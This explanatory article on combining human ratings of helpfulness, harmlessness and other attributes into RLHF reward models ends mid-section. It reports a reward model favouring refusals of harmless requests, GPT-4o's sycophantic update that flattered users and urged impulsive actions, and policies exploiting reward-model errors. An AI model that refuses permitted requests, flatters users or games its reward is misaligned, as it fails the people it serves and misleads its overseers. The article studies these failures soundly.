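# Combining ratings of helpfulness, harmlessness and other attributes into one reward model when raters may misreport

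## What raters score and how the scores become a reward

Developers first train a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to answer questions well or hold back dangerous advice. To develop these tendencies, they train it further on human judgements of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge sample answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second program scores highly.

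People usually judge an answer on several qualities, including whether it helps, could hurt someone, is true and is pleasant to read. They also disagree with each other. Their judgments have to be combined into one number per answer, and researchers do not agree on how to do that.

A rater, also called an annotator, labeler or evaluator, is a person who judges model answers for training. An attribute is one quality on which raters judge an answer, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

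### From judgements to a trained model

RLHF works because judging answers is easier than writing them or specifying what makes them good. Many people who could not write a decent poem can tell which of two is better, and nobody can write rules that identify the good answer to every question. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, adds that developers use such judgements where there is no right answer. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot determine which of two explanations is clearer.

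Raters read a prompt (the user's message) and judge one or more answers to it. The developer then fits a reward model to these judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. One way to build it is to replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that outputs a number instead of text.

Raters see only a tiny share of the answers a model could give, so the reward model has to generalise from their judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists three kinds of generalisation: to answers no rater saw, to prompts no rater saw, and to people who never rated anything.

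The last step is to train the language model itself. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human needs to look at these answers, and the policy also learns any errors the reward model makes about human opinion.

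### What the raters do

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, a 2026 Italian article in Punto Informatico, gives the number of replies as four. The contractor marks each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

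That one mark covers several qualities. An instruction guide that Cox obtained defines an excellent reply as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors also look out for flattery, emojis, a patronising tone and "AI-speak", but they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If so, accuracy is part of the definition of an excellent reply but barely affects the mark.

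The guidelines also change frequently and have at times contradicted one another, according to one contractor in International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. If this is typical, a score of 5 may not mean the same thing from one month to the next.

Other projects can involve many more people than Project Lily. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document according to which some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors.

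Other companies give raters a somewhat different task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a worker on Google's Gemini models who read a prompt and two sample answers, chose the answer that better followed the guidelines, and then rated it for any violations.

### Ratings and comparisons

Raters produce two kinds of data, ratings and comparisons. A rating is a number that a rater gives to one answer. When raters judge attributes separately, they give the answer a number for each attribute. A comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt.

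In a fictional example, a user asks a medical question and the model produces two answers. The full answer gives all the details the user asked for, including some that could cause harm if misused. The careful answer leaves those out and refers the user to a doctor. Three raters score each answer from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, where a higher harmlessness score means a safer answer.

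| | Full answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Sum | Careful answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (9, 3) | 12 | (6, 7) | 13 |
| Rater 2 | (8, 5) | 13 | (7, 10) | 17 |
| Rater 3 | (10, 9) | 19 | (6, 9) | 15 |
| Average | (9, 5.67) | 14.67 | (6.33, 8.67) | 15 |

Adding the two attributes and averaging over the raters gives the careful answer 15 and the full answer 14.67. Rater 3, however, put the full answer four points ahead.

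If the developer had asked for comparisons instead, and each rater had chosen by their own sums, raters 1 and 2 would have picked the careful answer and rater 3 the full one. These choices would not record how strong each preference was. Rater 1 prefers the careful answer by one point and rater 3 prefers the full answer by four, but each preference would count as one choice.

Some comparison formats also record roughly how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used by the developers of the early Claude models, that has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one answer. In practice, Lambert writes, almost everyone reduces the data to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model and stores ratings separately. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons,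 since any two answers with different ratings form a pair, so four answers with four different ratings give six comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices back to scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

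$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability.

Fitting means looking for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the medical example, two raters chose the careful answer and one chose the full answer. Write $d$ for the careful answer's lead in score. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of those three choices:

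$$2\ln(1 + e^{-d}) + \ln(1 + e^{d})$$

At $d = 0$ the loss is about 2.08. At $d = 2$ it is higher, about 2.38, because such a large lead makes the third rater's choice very unlikely. The minimum, about 1.91, is at $d = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, where the formula gives the careful answer a probability of two thirds, the share of raters who chose it.

A real reward model cannot fit the score gap for each pair of answers independently, because it uses the same parameters to score all answers to all prompts. The gap it learns for one pair therefore also depends on which answers raters chose in other pairs.

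The policy then trains on these scores, with a brake. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and a number $\beta$ sets how hard the reward pulls against that penalty. In the ideal case, where training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer $y$ follows a simple rule:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. Suppose the starting model gave only the full and the careful answer, each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the careful answer two thirds of the time, which matches the two-to-one split among the three raters. With $\beta = 5$, the odds become $2^5$, or 32 to 1, and the careful answer appears 97% of the time. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large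 in the policy, because strong optimisation turns small gaps in score into large shifts in probability.

### Two aggregations at once

Choosing a winner from the twelve ratings in the table took two steps. The first combined attributes by adding each rater's helpfulness and harmlessness marks for each response. The second combined raters by averaging the three sums for each response. Researchers call a formula for either step an aggregation rule. The order of the steps does not matter with sums and averages, but it can change the result with other rules.

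Each operation involves a choice. Adding the marks treats helpfulness and harmlessness as equally important. Attribute weights set how much each attribute counts, and in this example a small change in them reverses the result. The full answer leads by 2.67 points on average helpfulness and trails by 3 on average harmlessness, so it loses at equal weights but wins once helpfulness carries more than about 53% of the weight.

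Averaging over raters gives these three people equal weight and relies on them being the right three people. Hiring a fourth rater who shares rater 3's opinions exactly would make the full answer win by 15.75 to 15. That hire would change what the model tells people about their medicines, even though the formula stayed the same.

Developers who collect overall judgements do not write down how the attributes are weighed against each other. A contractor who gives a reply a single mark out of 7, or picks the better of two answers, weighs warmth, accuracy and safety in their head, and each contractor may weigh them differently. The guidelines influence this weighing but do not fix it. The Bradley–Terry fit then combines the contractors' judgements. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters really do disagree, the fit is more than a statistical exercise, because it implicitly settles trade-offs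 between competing values and obscures how they were settled.

According to the same survey, many prominent systems combine raters even earlier, replacing their judgements on a pair of answers with the majority's choice and treating the rest as noise. In the medical example, the training data would then hold one line for the pair, "careful beats full", and Rater 3's judgement would be discarded before the fitting began. Nothing in that line would limit the careful answer's lead, because the loss for a single choice, taken on its own, keeps falling as the lead grows.

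Little of this work is public, so it is hard to establish how often developers choose both rules openly. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process that follows pretraining. Companies and their data suppliers agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders normally never see. In 2022 OpenAI released the full instructions for its InstructGPT model, with pages of guidance on how to rank answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, but it later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy. Very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and he names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. The claim that developers seldom choose both rules openly is therefore an inference from this secrecy and from how the standard method works, since nobody seems to have counted.

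### What divides the field

Whether the careful answer deserved to win depends in part on how attributes ought to be combined. Rater 1 gave the full answer a 3 for harmlessness, but because the scores were added, its 9 for helpfulness made up for most of that. Some researchers think this is fine as long as the weights are right. Others hold that an answer below some level of safety should lose however helpful it is.

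Whether averaging makes sense also depends on what a rating is. Raters 1 and 3 gave the same full answer 3 and 9 for harmlessness. If a rating is a measurement, at least one of them has misjudged the answer, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce the error. If it is closer to a vote, both may be right about what they can accept, and averaging is a decision about whose standards the model will follow. The standard method treats ratings as measurements, though mostly implicitly, by assuming that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared truth.

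A developer also has to decide what to do about misreports, which are ratings or comparisons that differ from the rater's own view. A misreport could come from someone like the third rater, who lost by a third of a point and might want a different result, or like the contractor who told Cox about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose.

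## The case for measuring each attribute and adding the scores up

If ratings are measurements, the full answer in the medical example is harmless to some real degree, and its marks of 3 and 9 are noisy readings of that degree. More readings or clearer instructions bring the estimate closer to it. The developer has to estimate every attribute well and decide how much each one counts. The reward is then a weighted sum:

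$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\hat q_k(y)$$

Here $\hat q_k(y)$ is the estimated quality of answer $y$ on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight.

Scoring each attribute lets a developer fix each part of the reward on its own. If a model rambles, the developer can check whether the verbosity estimates are wrong, or change the weight on verbosity. With a single overall rating out of 7, the developer can only change the rating instructions and collect new ratings.

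### Anthropic's pooled preference model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, partly followed this approach in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how its researchers collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one task, raters chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful output and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers then fitted one preference model, their name for a reward model, to both sets together.

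The two sets of comparisons conflicted, because a refusal is nearly always harmless but hardly ever helpful. A preference model fitted to only one set did worse than chance on the other, while a model fitted to both handled both. But pooling sets the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness only indirectly, through the number of comparisons of each kind, and nobody can determine that weight by inspecting the finished model.

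A reward model fitted to a single score can strongly favor refusals, even when the request is harmless. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a model with eight billion parameters to about 70,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's. On test pairs where refusing is right, the model preferred the refusal 99.3% of the time. On pairs where the request only looks dangerous and helping is right, it preferred the helpful answer 13.6% of the time. When they started from a model that other researchers had already trained to score answers, the second figure rose to 60%.

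### HelpSteer2, from ratings to a total

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets collect a separate rating for each attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, complained that existing preference datasets do not specify what makes one answer more helpful than another, so a reward model can learn to favor long answers when raters actually liked the content. They had raters score overall helpfulness and four attributes they thought contributed to it: correctness and coherence, because users need both to trust an answer; complexity, because people tend to trust experts; and verbosity, because earlier work had found that people prefer longer answers. In a linear regression over the 37,120 rated answers, the four attributes accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. The other 27% is some mixture of rater error and qualities people like that the four attributes don't cover.

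Each answer in that dataset had one rater. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) spent much more on each rating. It used about 1,000 raters in the United States, engaged through the contractor Scale AI. Raters saw a prompt and two answers, and scored each answer from 0 to 4 on each of the five attributes. A 4 for helpfulness means the answer fully meets the spirit of the request, and a 4 for correctness means nothing in it is false or missing. The verbosity and complexity scales don't run from bad to good. A 4 for verbosity means the answer is long for what the user asked, and a 4 for complexity means an expert could have written it.

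Three raters scored every answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it, and the dataset kept the ratings from the three of the five who agreed most. If those three helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, Wang and colleagues discarded the prompt and both its answers, which removed about 10% of the samples. Scale AI also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The final dataset of 21,362 rated answers excludes about half of all annotations.

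Suppose five raters score an answer 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 for helpfulness. The procedure keeps 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.67, whereas all five scores average 2.4. Whether dropping the low scores improves the estimate depends on why two raters gave them, and the procedure doesn't collect their reasons.

Wang and colleagues tracked agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their version penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and the filtering of raters, and to 0.791 after the final round of filtering. For coherence, it rose from 0.169 to 0.428. Some of this rise is automatic because filtering keeps the ratings that agree, so the higher kappa does not by itself prove that the scores became more accurate.

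The reward model has five outputs, one per attribute. Wang and colleagues trained it by regression, minimizing the squared differences between its predictions and the raters' scores. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these predictions share one scale across prompts, so a response that scores 4 rates higher than one that scores 2 even when they answer different prompts.

The last step is to choose the weights. For the version built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Wang and colleagues published weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. An example from their rating guidelines shows how the weighted sum works. A user pastes a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is just "No", and the other is a full sentence stating that there are none.

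| Attribute | Weight | "No": rating | Contribution | Full sentence: rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.80 |
| **Total** | | | **7.60** | | **6.70** |

The one-word answer scores 0.9 higher. Its higher helpfulness rating accounts for 0.65 of that. The other 0.25 is the net effect of style, since the full sentence gains 0.55 for slightly more sophisticated language but loses 0.8 for length. The weights also set the trade-offs between attributes, so half a point of correctness offsets a full point of verbosity.

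In another example from the guidelines, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one answer tells them that their body and soul may be tainted. That answer scores 2.7 in total, against 6.75 for a sensible list of treatments. It also fails the guidelines' safety check, but that pass-or-fail mark is not among the five outputs, so the answer scores lower only because it is useless and false. A dangerous answer that was correct and well written would lose no points, which is one reason other researchers want limits that no other score can offset.

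Wang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the values that scored highest on RewardBench, rather than by judging how much correctness ought to matter. RewardBench is a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model scores a point by ranking the better one higher. Wang and colleagues then reported their results on the same benchmark, where the 70B model scored 88.8% and a 340B model with its own weights scored 92.0%. Li and colleagues object that such a search risks leaking information about the test into the model. The weights also reflect whatever the makers of the benchmark counted as better.

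When Wang and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, they kept only the reward weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped the penalty on verbosity. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

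HelpSteer2 is good evidence that careful measurement improves a reward model. The same 70B model scored 73.9% on RewardBench when trained on Anthropic's more than 160,000 comparisons, 66.1% when trained on the older HelpSteer ratings, and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs of carefully rated answers. Some of that gap may come from the stronger models that wrote the newer answers, and some from the search for the weights used to add up the scores.

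Researchers were still using the five attributes in 2026, but not always with human raters. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score answers from 0 to 9 on each. Their quality reward was the unweighted average of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The policy learned to predict the complexity and verbosity of its own answers, but it was not rewarded for more or less of either.

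### Joining comparisons with attribute scores

Careful attribute ratings are expensive, so the datasets stay small, while comparisons between responses are plentiful. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used both to train one language model with two output layers. One layer produces a single score and is trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other produces a score for each attribute and is trained on ratings by regression. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of data shape the same internal representation, and the two datasets need not share any prompts.

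On RewardBench, a 2B-parameter model trained only on 40,000 comparisons scored 64.2%. Adding the HelpSteer2 ratings during training raised the accuracy of its single score to 71.0%. The attribute outputs gained more: in a 7B model, the accuracy of their average rose from 66.0% with ratings alone to 79.9% with joint training on ratings and comparisons. With learned weights, a 7B model reached 89.0%, about the same as Nvidia's 70B model (88.8%) and behind the 340B model (92.0%). In one setting, however, the attribute outputs got worse at telling good answers from excellent ones, falling from 65.1% to 61.0%.

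The more important test is whether a reward model stays accurate when a policy is trained to maximise its score. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against each reward model and judged the results with a larger reward model that had been trained on far more human comparisons. With the comparison-only model, the policy's own reward kept climbing while the larger model's score rose slowly and then fell, which usually means the policy is exploiting errors in its reward. With the jointly trained model, both scores kept rising. Averaging the scores of separately trained comparison and attribute models was less reliable. When used to pick the best of many sampled answers, the average did worse than the comparison-only model because the attribute model was weaker.

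The judge in these experiments was a model, so they show robustness as measured by a better proxy for human opinion, not by people. Zhang and colleagues prove that a high single score guarantees a decent average attribute score, assuming that attribute ratings and comparisons broadly agree. That assumption is plausible for correctness and helpfulness. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard case where it can fail, and HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness ratings to test this.

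### Weighting attributes by how spread out their scores are

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, proposed a way of setting weights that needs no benchmark search. They took ten safety rules, such as a rule against stereotyping, and had a language model, Llama 3 70B, score both answers in the 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. For every rule they computed the entropy of its scores, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values:

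$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\ln p_k(z)$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that received score $z$ on rule $k$. They also checked how often each rule alone picked the answer that human raters had preferred. Rules with high entropy picked worse, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 across the combined data. So they gave each rule a weight that shrinks as its entropy grows:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

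The constant $\tau$, set to 2 in the paper, controls how strongly the penalty lowers a rule's weight. In an invented example with two rules, one gives 1 to 90% of answers and 0 to the rest, for an entropy of 0.33. The other spreads its scores evenly over five values, for an entropy of 1.61. Their weights are about 0.66 and 0.34.

The method scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights on the same ten outputs, 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights, and 82.7% for a single Bradley–Terry score from the same starting model. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five test sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

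The theory behind ENCORE is weaker than its results. Li and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training gives almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, but in the proof this means a rule that does not score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. A high-entropy rule can still be useful, since a perfect measurement of a quality that varies evenly across answers would have the highest possible entropy. ENCORE also gives the largest weight to a rule that scores every answer the same, because its entropy is zero, even though it cannot tell any two answers apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge this last case but consider it unlikely in practice.

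ENCORE's weights reflect how well a rule predicts human choices, but a developer may want them to reflect how much the rule matters. Under this formula, even a very important attribute loses influence if it is hard to score. With human raters, the formula would also give less weight to attributes that people disagree about. Li and colleagues did not test this, since a language model supplied all their scores.

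### Misreports as noise

To someone who treats ratings as measurements, misreporting is error in the data, whether it comes from a careless rater or from one like the contractor who told Cox about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. The remedy is to do as Nvidia did and hire several raters per answer, drop those who disagree with the rest and combine the remaining ratings, which doesn't require knowing why a rating was wrong.

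Averaging works well against one kind of error. Write rater $i$'s report as

$$x_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $e_i$ is that rater's private error, and $b$ is an error that all the raters share. If the private errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ reports has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and no shared error, the typical error is 0.58 with three raters and 0.1 with a hundred. Adding raters does not reduce shared error, so with a shared error of half a point, the typical error is 0.76 with three raters and still 0.51 with a hundred.

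Agreement checks also miss the shared bias $b$, because it cancels in the difference between two reports, $x_i - x_j$. They can even increase the error. Suppose an answer deserves a 1 for helpfulness, but three of five raters give it a 4 because its confident tone misled them. Nvidia's procedure keeps the three 4s and drops the two accurate scores, so the remaining raters agree perfectly.

Raters can make the same errors for ordinary reasons. They work from the same guidelines, so an ambiguity misleads them in the same way. They may come from the same place, and Wang and colleagues list their all-American pool of raters as a possible source of bias. They may also want the same thing from the model and skew their scores to get it. In the data, their agreement looks like that of raters who have correctly noticed something.

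### Do separate scores measure separate things?

Giving each attribute its own weight makes sense only if the attributes are distinct enough. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, up from 0.85 in the first dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the quality of the answers, nearly all of which were coherent, leaving factual accuracy as the deciding factor in helpfulness. The guidelines may also contribute, since they describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", and raters would be unlikely to call a mostly wrong answer excellent overall. In the published formula, 59% of the positive weight goes to these two highly correlated scores.

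Separate scores are useful where the correlations between attributes are low. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06, which lets a developer put a negative weight on length without also penalising good answers. When two attributes are nearly the same, averaging their scores should reduce error only if the errors are independent. That is unlikely, because the same rater gives both scores in one sitting and is likely to raise both for an answer they like.

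An output's label may also fail to describe what it measures. The reward model ArmoRM has 19 outputs with names such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, and a small network that sets their weights for each prompt. An informal audit tested the outputs one at a time on 800 of Anthropic's comparisons. Only the readability output agreed with the human choice at least 65% of the time, the audit's threshold for a valid label. The safety output agreed 52% of the time and the helpfulness output 43%.

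That result is less damning than it sounds, because those comparisons come from a dataset that mixes choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness, and a helpfulness score should mispredict pairs in which raters picked the safer answer. On pairs from HelpSteer2 that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity output was right 95% of the time. Some doubt remains, since on 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness output was right 67% of the time, while the outputs labelled safety and harmlessness were right 71% of the time. The margin and the sample are small, but the result is enough to make a developer hesitate before raising the weight on "safety" and expecting only safety to change.

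### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

The best-documented failure of a weighted reward in a deployed product is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and sets the signals' relative weights. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

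OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement on the episode, admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

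A signal can lose influence when another signal's weight rises, even if its own weight stays the same. OpenAI's weights are not public, so this example uses invented ones. An honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, which has weight 1, and 2 points lower on user feedback. If user feedback has weight 0.3, the honest answer's total is 0.4 higher. If it has weight 0.6, the honest answer's total is 0.2 lower, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards flattery on every such prompt.

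This could happen without anyone misreporting. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer probably did like it, and many users like being agreed with. As measures of answer quality, their ratings all err in the same direction, so collecting more clicks would not have helped. OpenAI's small user trials before release had the same problem because they also measured what users liked, and the results were favorable. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

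Defenders of weighted sums can argue that OpenAI could have kept the clicks in the reward if it had measured sycophancy and given it a negative weight, as Nvidia did with verbosity. OpenAI's response partly supports this argument, since it is adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. But a developer can only put a weight on a fault it has thought to measure, and OpenAI's release checks did not track sycophancy at the time. OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when its other metrics look good, which is a stronger guarantee than any finite weight in a sum can give.

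## The case for limits that a high score elsewhere cannot offset

A weighted sum trades attributes against each other at the same rate whether the answer is nearly perfect or badly wrong. Many researchers think each additional unit of harm should take more helpfulness to offset as an answer gets more dangerous, and some think that past a certain point no amount of helpfulness should offset the harm.

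Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and a developer scores three possible answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety (the numbers are invented). A full answer that includes the lethal dose scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. A careful answer that gives only general guidance scores 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. With equal weights, the full answer and the refusal tie at 0.55, and the careful answer comes last at 0.525.

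The careful answer loses whatever the weights. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the full answer scores $0.1 + 0.9w$, the refusal $1 - 0.9w$ and the careful answer $0.6 - 0.15w$. The refusal wins when safety has more weight, and the full answer wins when helpfulness does. This depends on the careful answer being a slightly poor compromise, since it would win at equal weights if both its scores were 0.1 higher. But where good compromises are scarce, a weighted sum pushes towards one extreme or the other. *C-MORAL* (2026), on language models that design molecules, calls this "implicit sacrifice", where the model maximises an easy property by completely violating another.

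### Switching to a safety score

Meta used a simple alternative for its Llama 2 chat models, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes. It trained one reward model for helpfulness, $R_h$, and one for safety, $R_s$, and switched between them:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} R_s(y) & \text{if the prompt carries a risk tag or } R_s(y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the medicine question has no risk tag, the full answer gets its safety score of 0.1, the careful answer gets its helpfulness score of 0.45 and the refusal gets 0.1, so the careful answer wins. If it has a tag, only safety counts and the refusal wins with 1.0.

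The threshold is only as reliable as the safety model's scores. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below 0.15. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% of unsafe answers would receive their full helpfulness score. The rule also gives a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 a lower reward than a dangerous one with a safety score of 0.14.

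### Capping average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made safety a condition on the whole policy. Their raters marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. From the harmlessness data they trained a cost model $C$, which should give harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. The policy then had to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a cap:

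$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0$$

The developer sets $d$, and a larger $d$ makes the cap stricter. To enforce the cap, training uses a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d)$$

While average cost is above the cap, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for harm grows. Once it falls below the cap, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

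Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, adding new prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of answers their raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the final model much more helpful. The researchers then compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one attribute at the expense of the other. GPT-4 judged weights of 1 and 2 to be better than these but still worse than the moving multiplier.

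That comparison is weaker evidence against weighted sums than it seems. Once $\lambda$ settles, the policy is maximising $R - \lambda C$, which is a weighted sum. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ would lead to the same policy, so the cap's advantage may come from how the weight changed during training, or from the right weight lying between the seven values tested. The cap clearly lets a developer set a limit on harm and leave the weight to the training procedure.

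An average can also hide a lot. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of a model that answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although its second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". Their remedy counts only the positive costs:

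$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C(y), 0)]$$

The same two answers now average +2.5, and the very safe one no longer offsets the other. Peng and colleagues tested both versions on a model whose average cost was already under the cap even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average cap made the model no safer, while the per-answer penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

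Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, still cap the average but replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the cap. They prove that the policy exceeds the cap by at most $\varepsilon$ if the penalty is at least the largest possible helpfulness score divided by $\varepsilon$. If helpfulness goes up to 10 and the developer tolerates an excess of 0.1, the guarantee requires a penalty of at least 100. Their experiments used a moderate fixed penalty, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the models they trained. They reject per-answer limits as brittle because training would focus on the single worst answer. That objection seems weaker against Peng and colleagues' penalty, which averages the violations.

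Their more serious complaint concerns the cost model. A cap on cost needs a zero that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and comparisons only show which of two answers is less safe. Dai and colleagues trained on safety labels as well as comparisons, but five answers to a prompt have five labels and ten possible comparisons. The comparisons can then lead the model to mark a safe answer as unsafe because it is slightly less safe than another safe answer. In one example, Dai and colleagues' cost model marked as unsafe a harmless reply to a novelist's question about a lock-picking scene. Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone, and human evaluators preferred the resulting policy about 60% of the time.

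An average also fails to distinguish rare disasters from frequent minor harms. If one model gives a hundred answers that each cost 1, and another gives ninety-nine that cost 0 and one that costs 100, both have an average cost of 1. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that the trained policy should exceed any given cost no more often than a reference policy does. The developer then has to find a reference policy whose rate of disasters is acceptable.

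### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI built a limit into the reward for each answer when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward it uses for safety-related prompts:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

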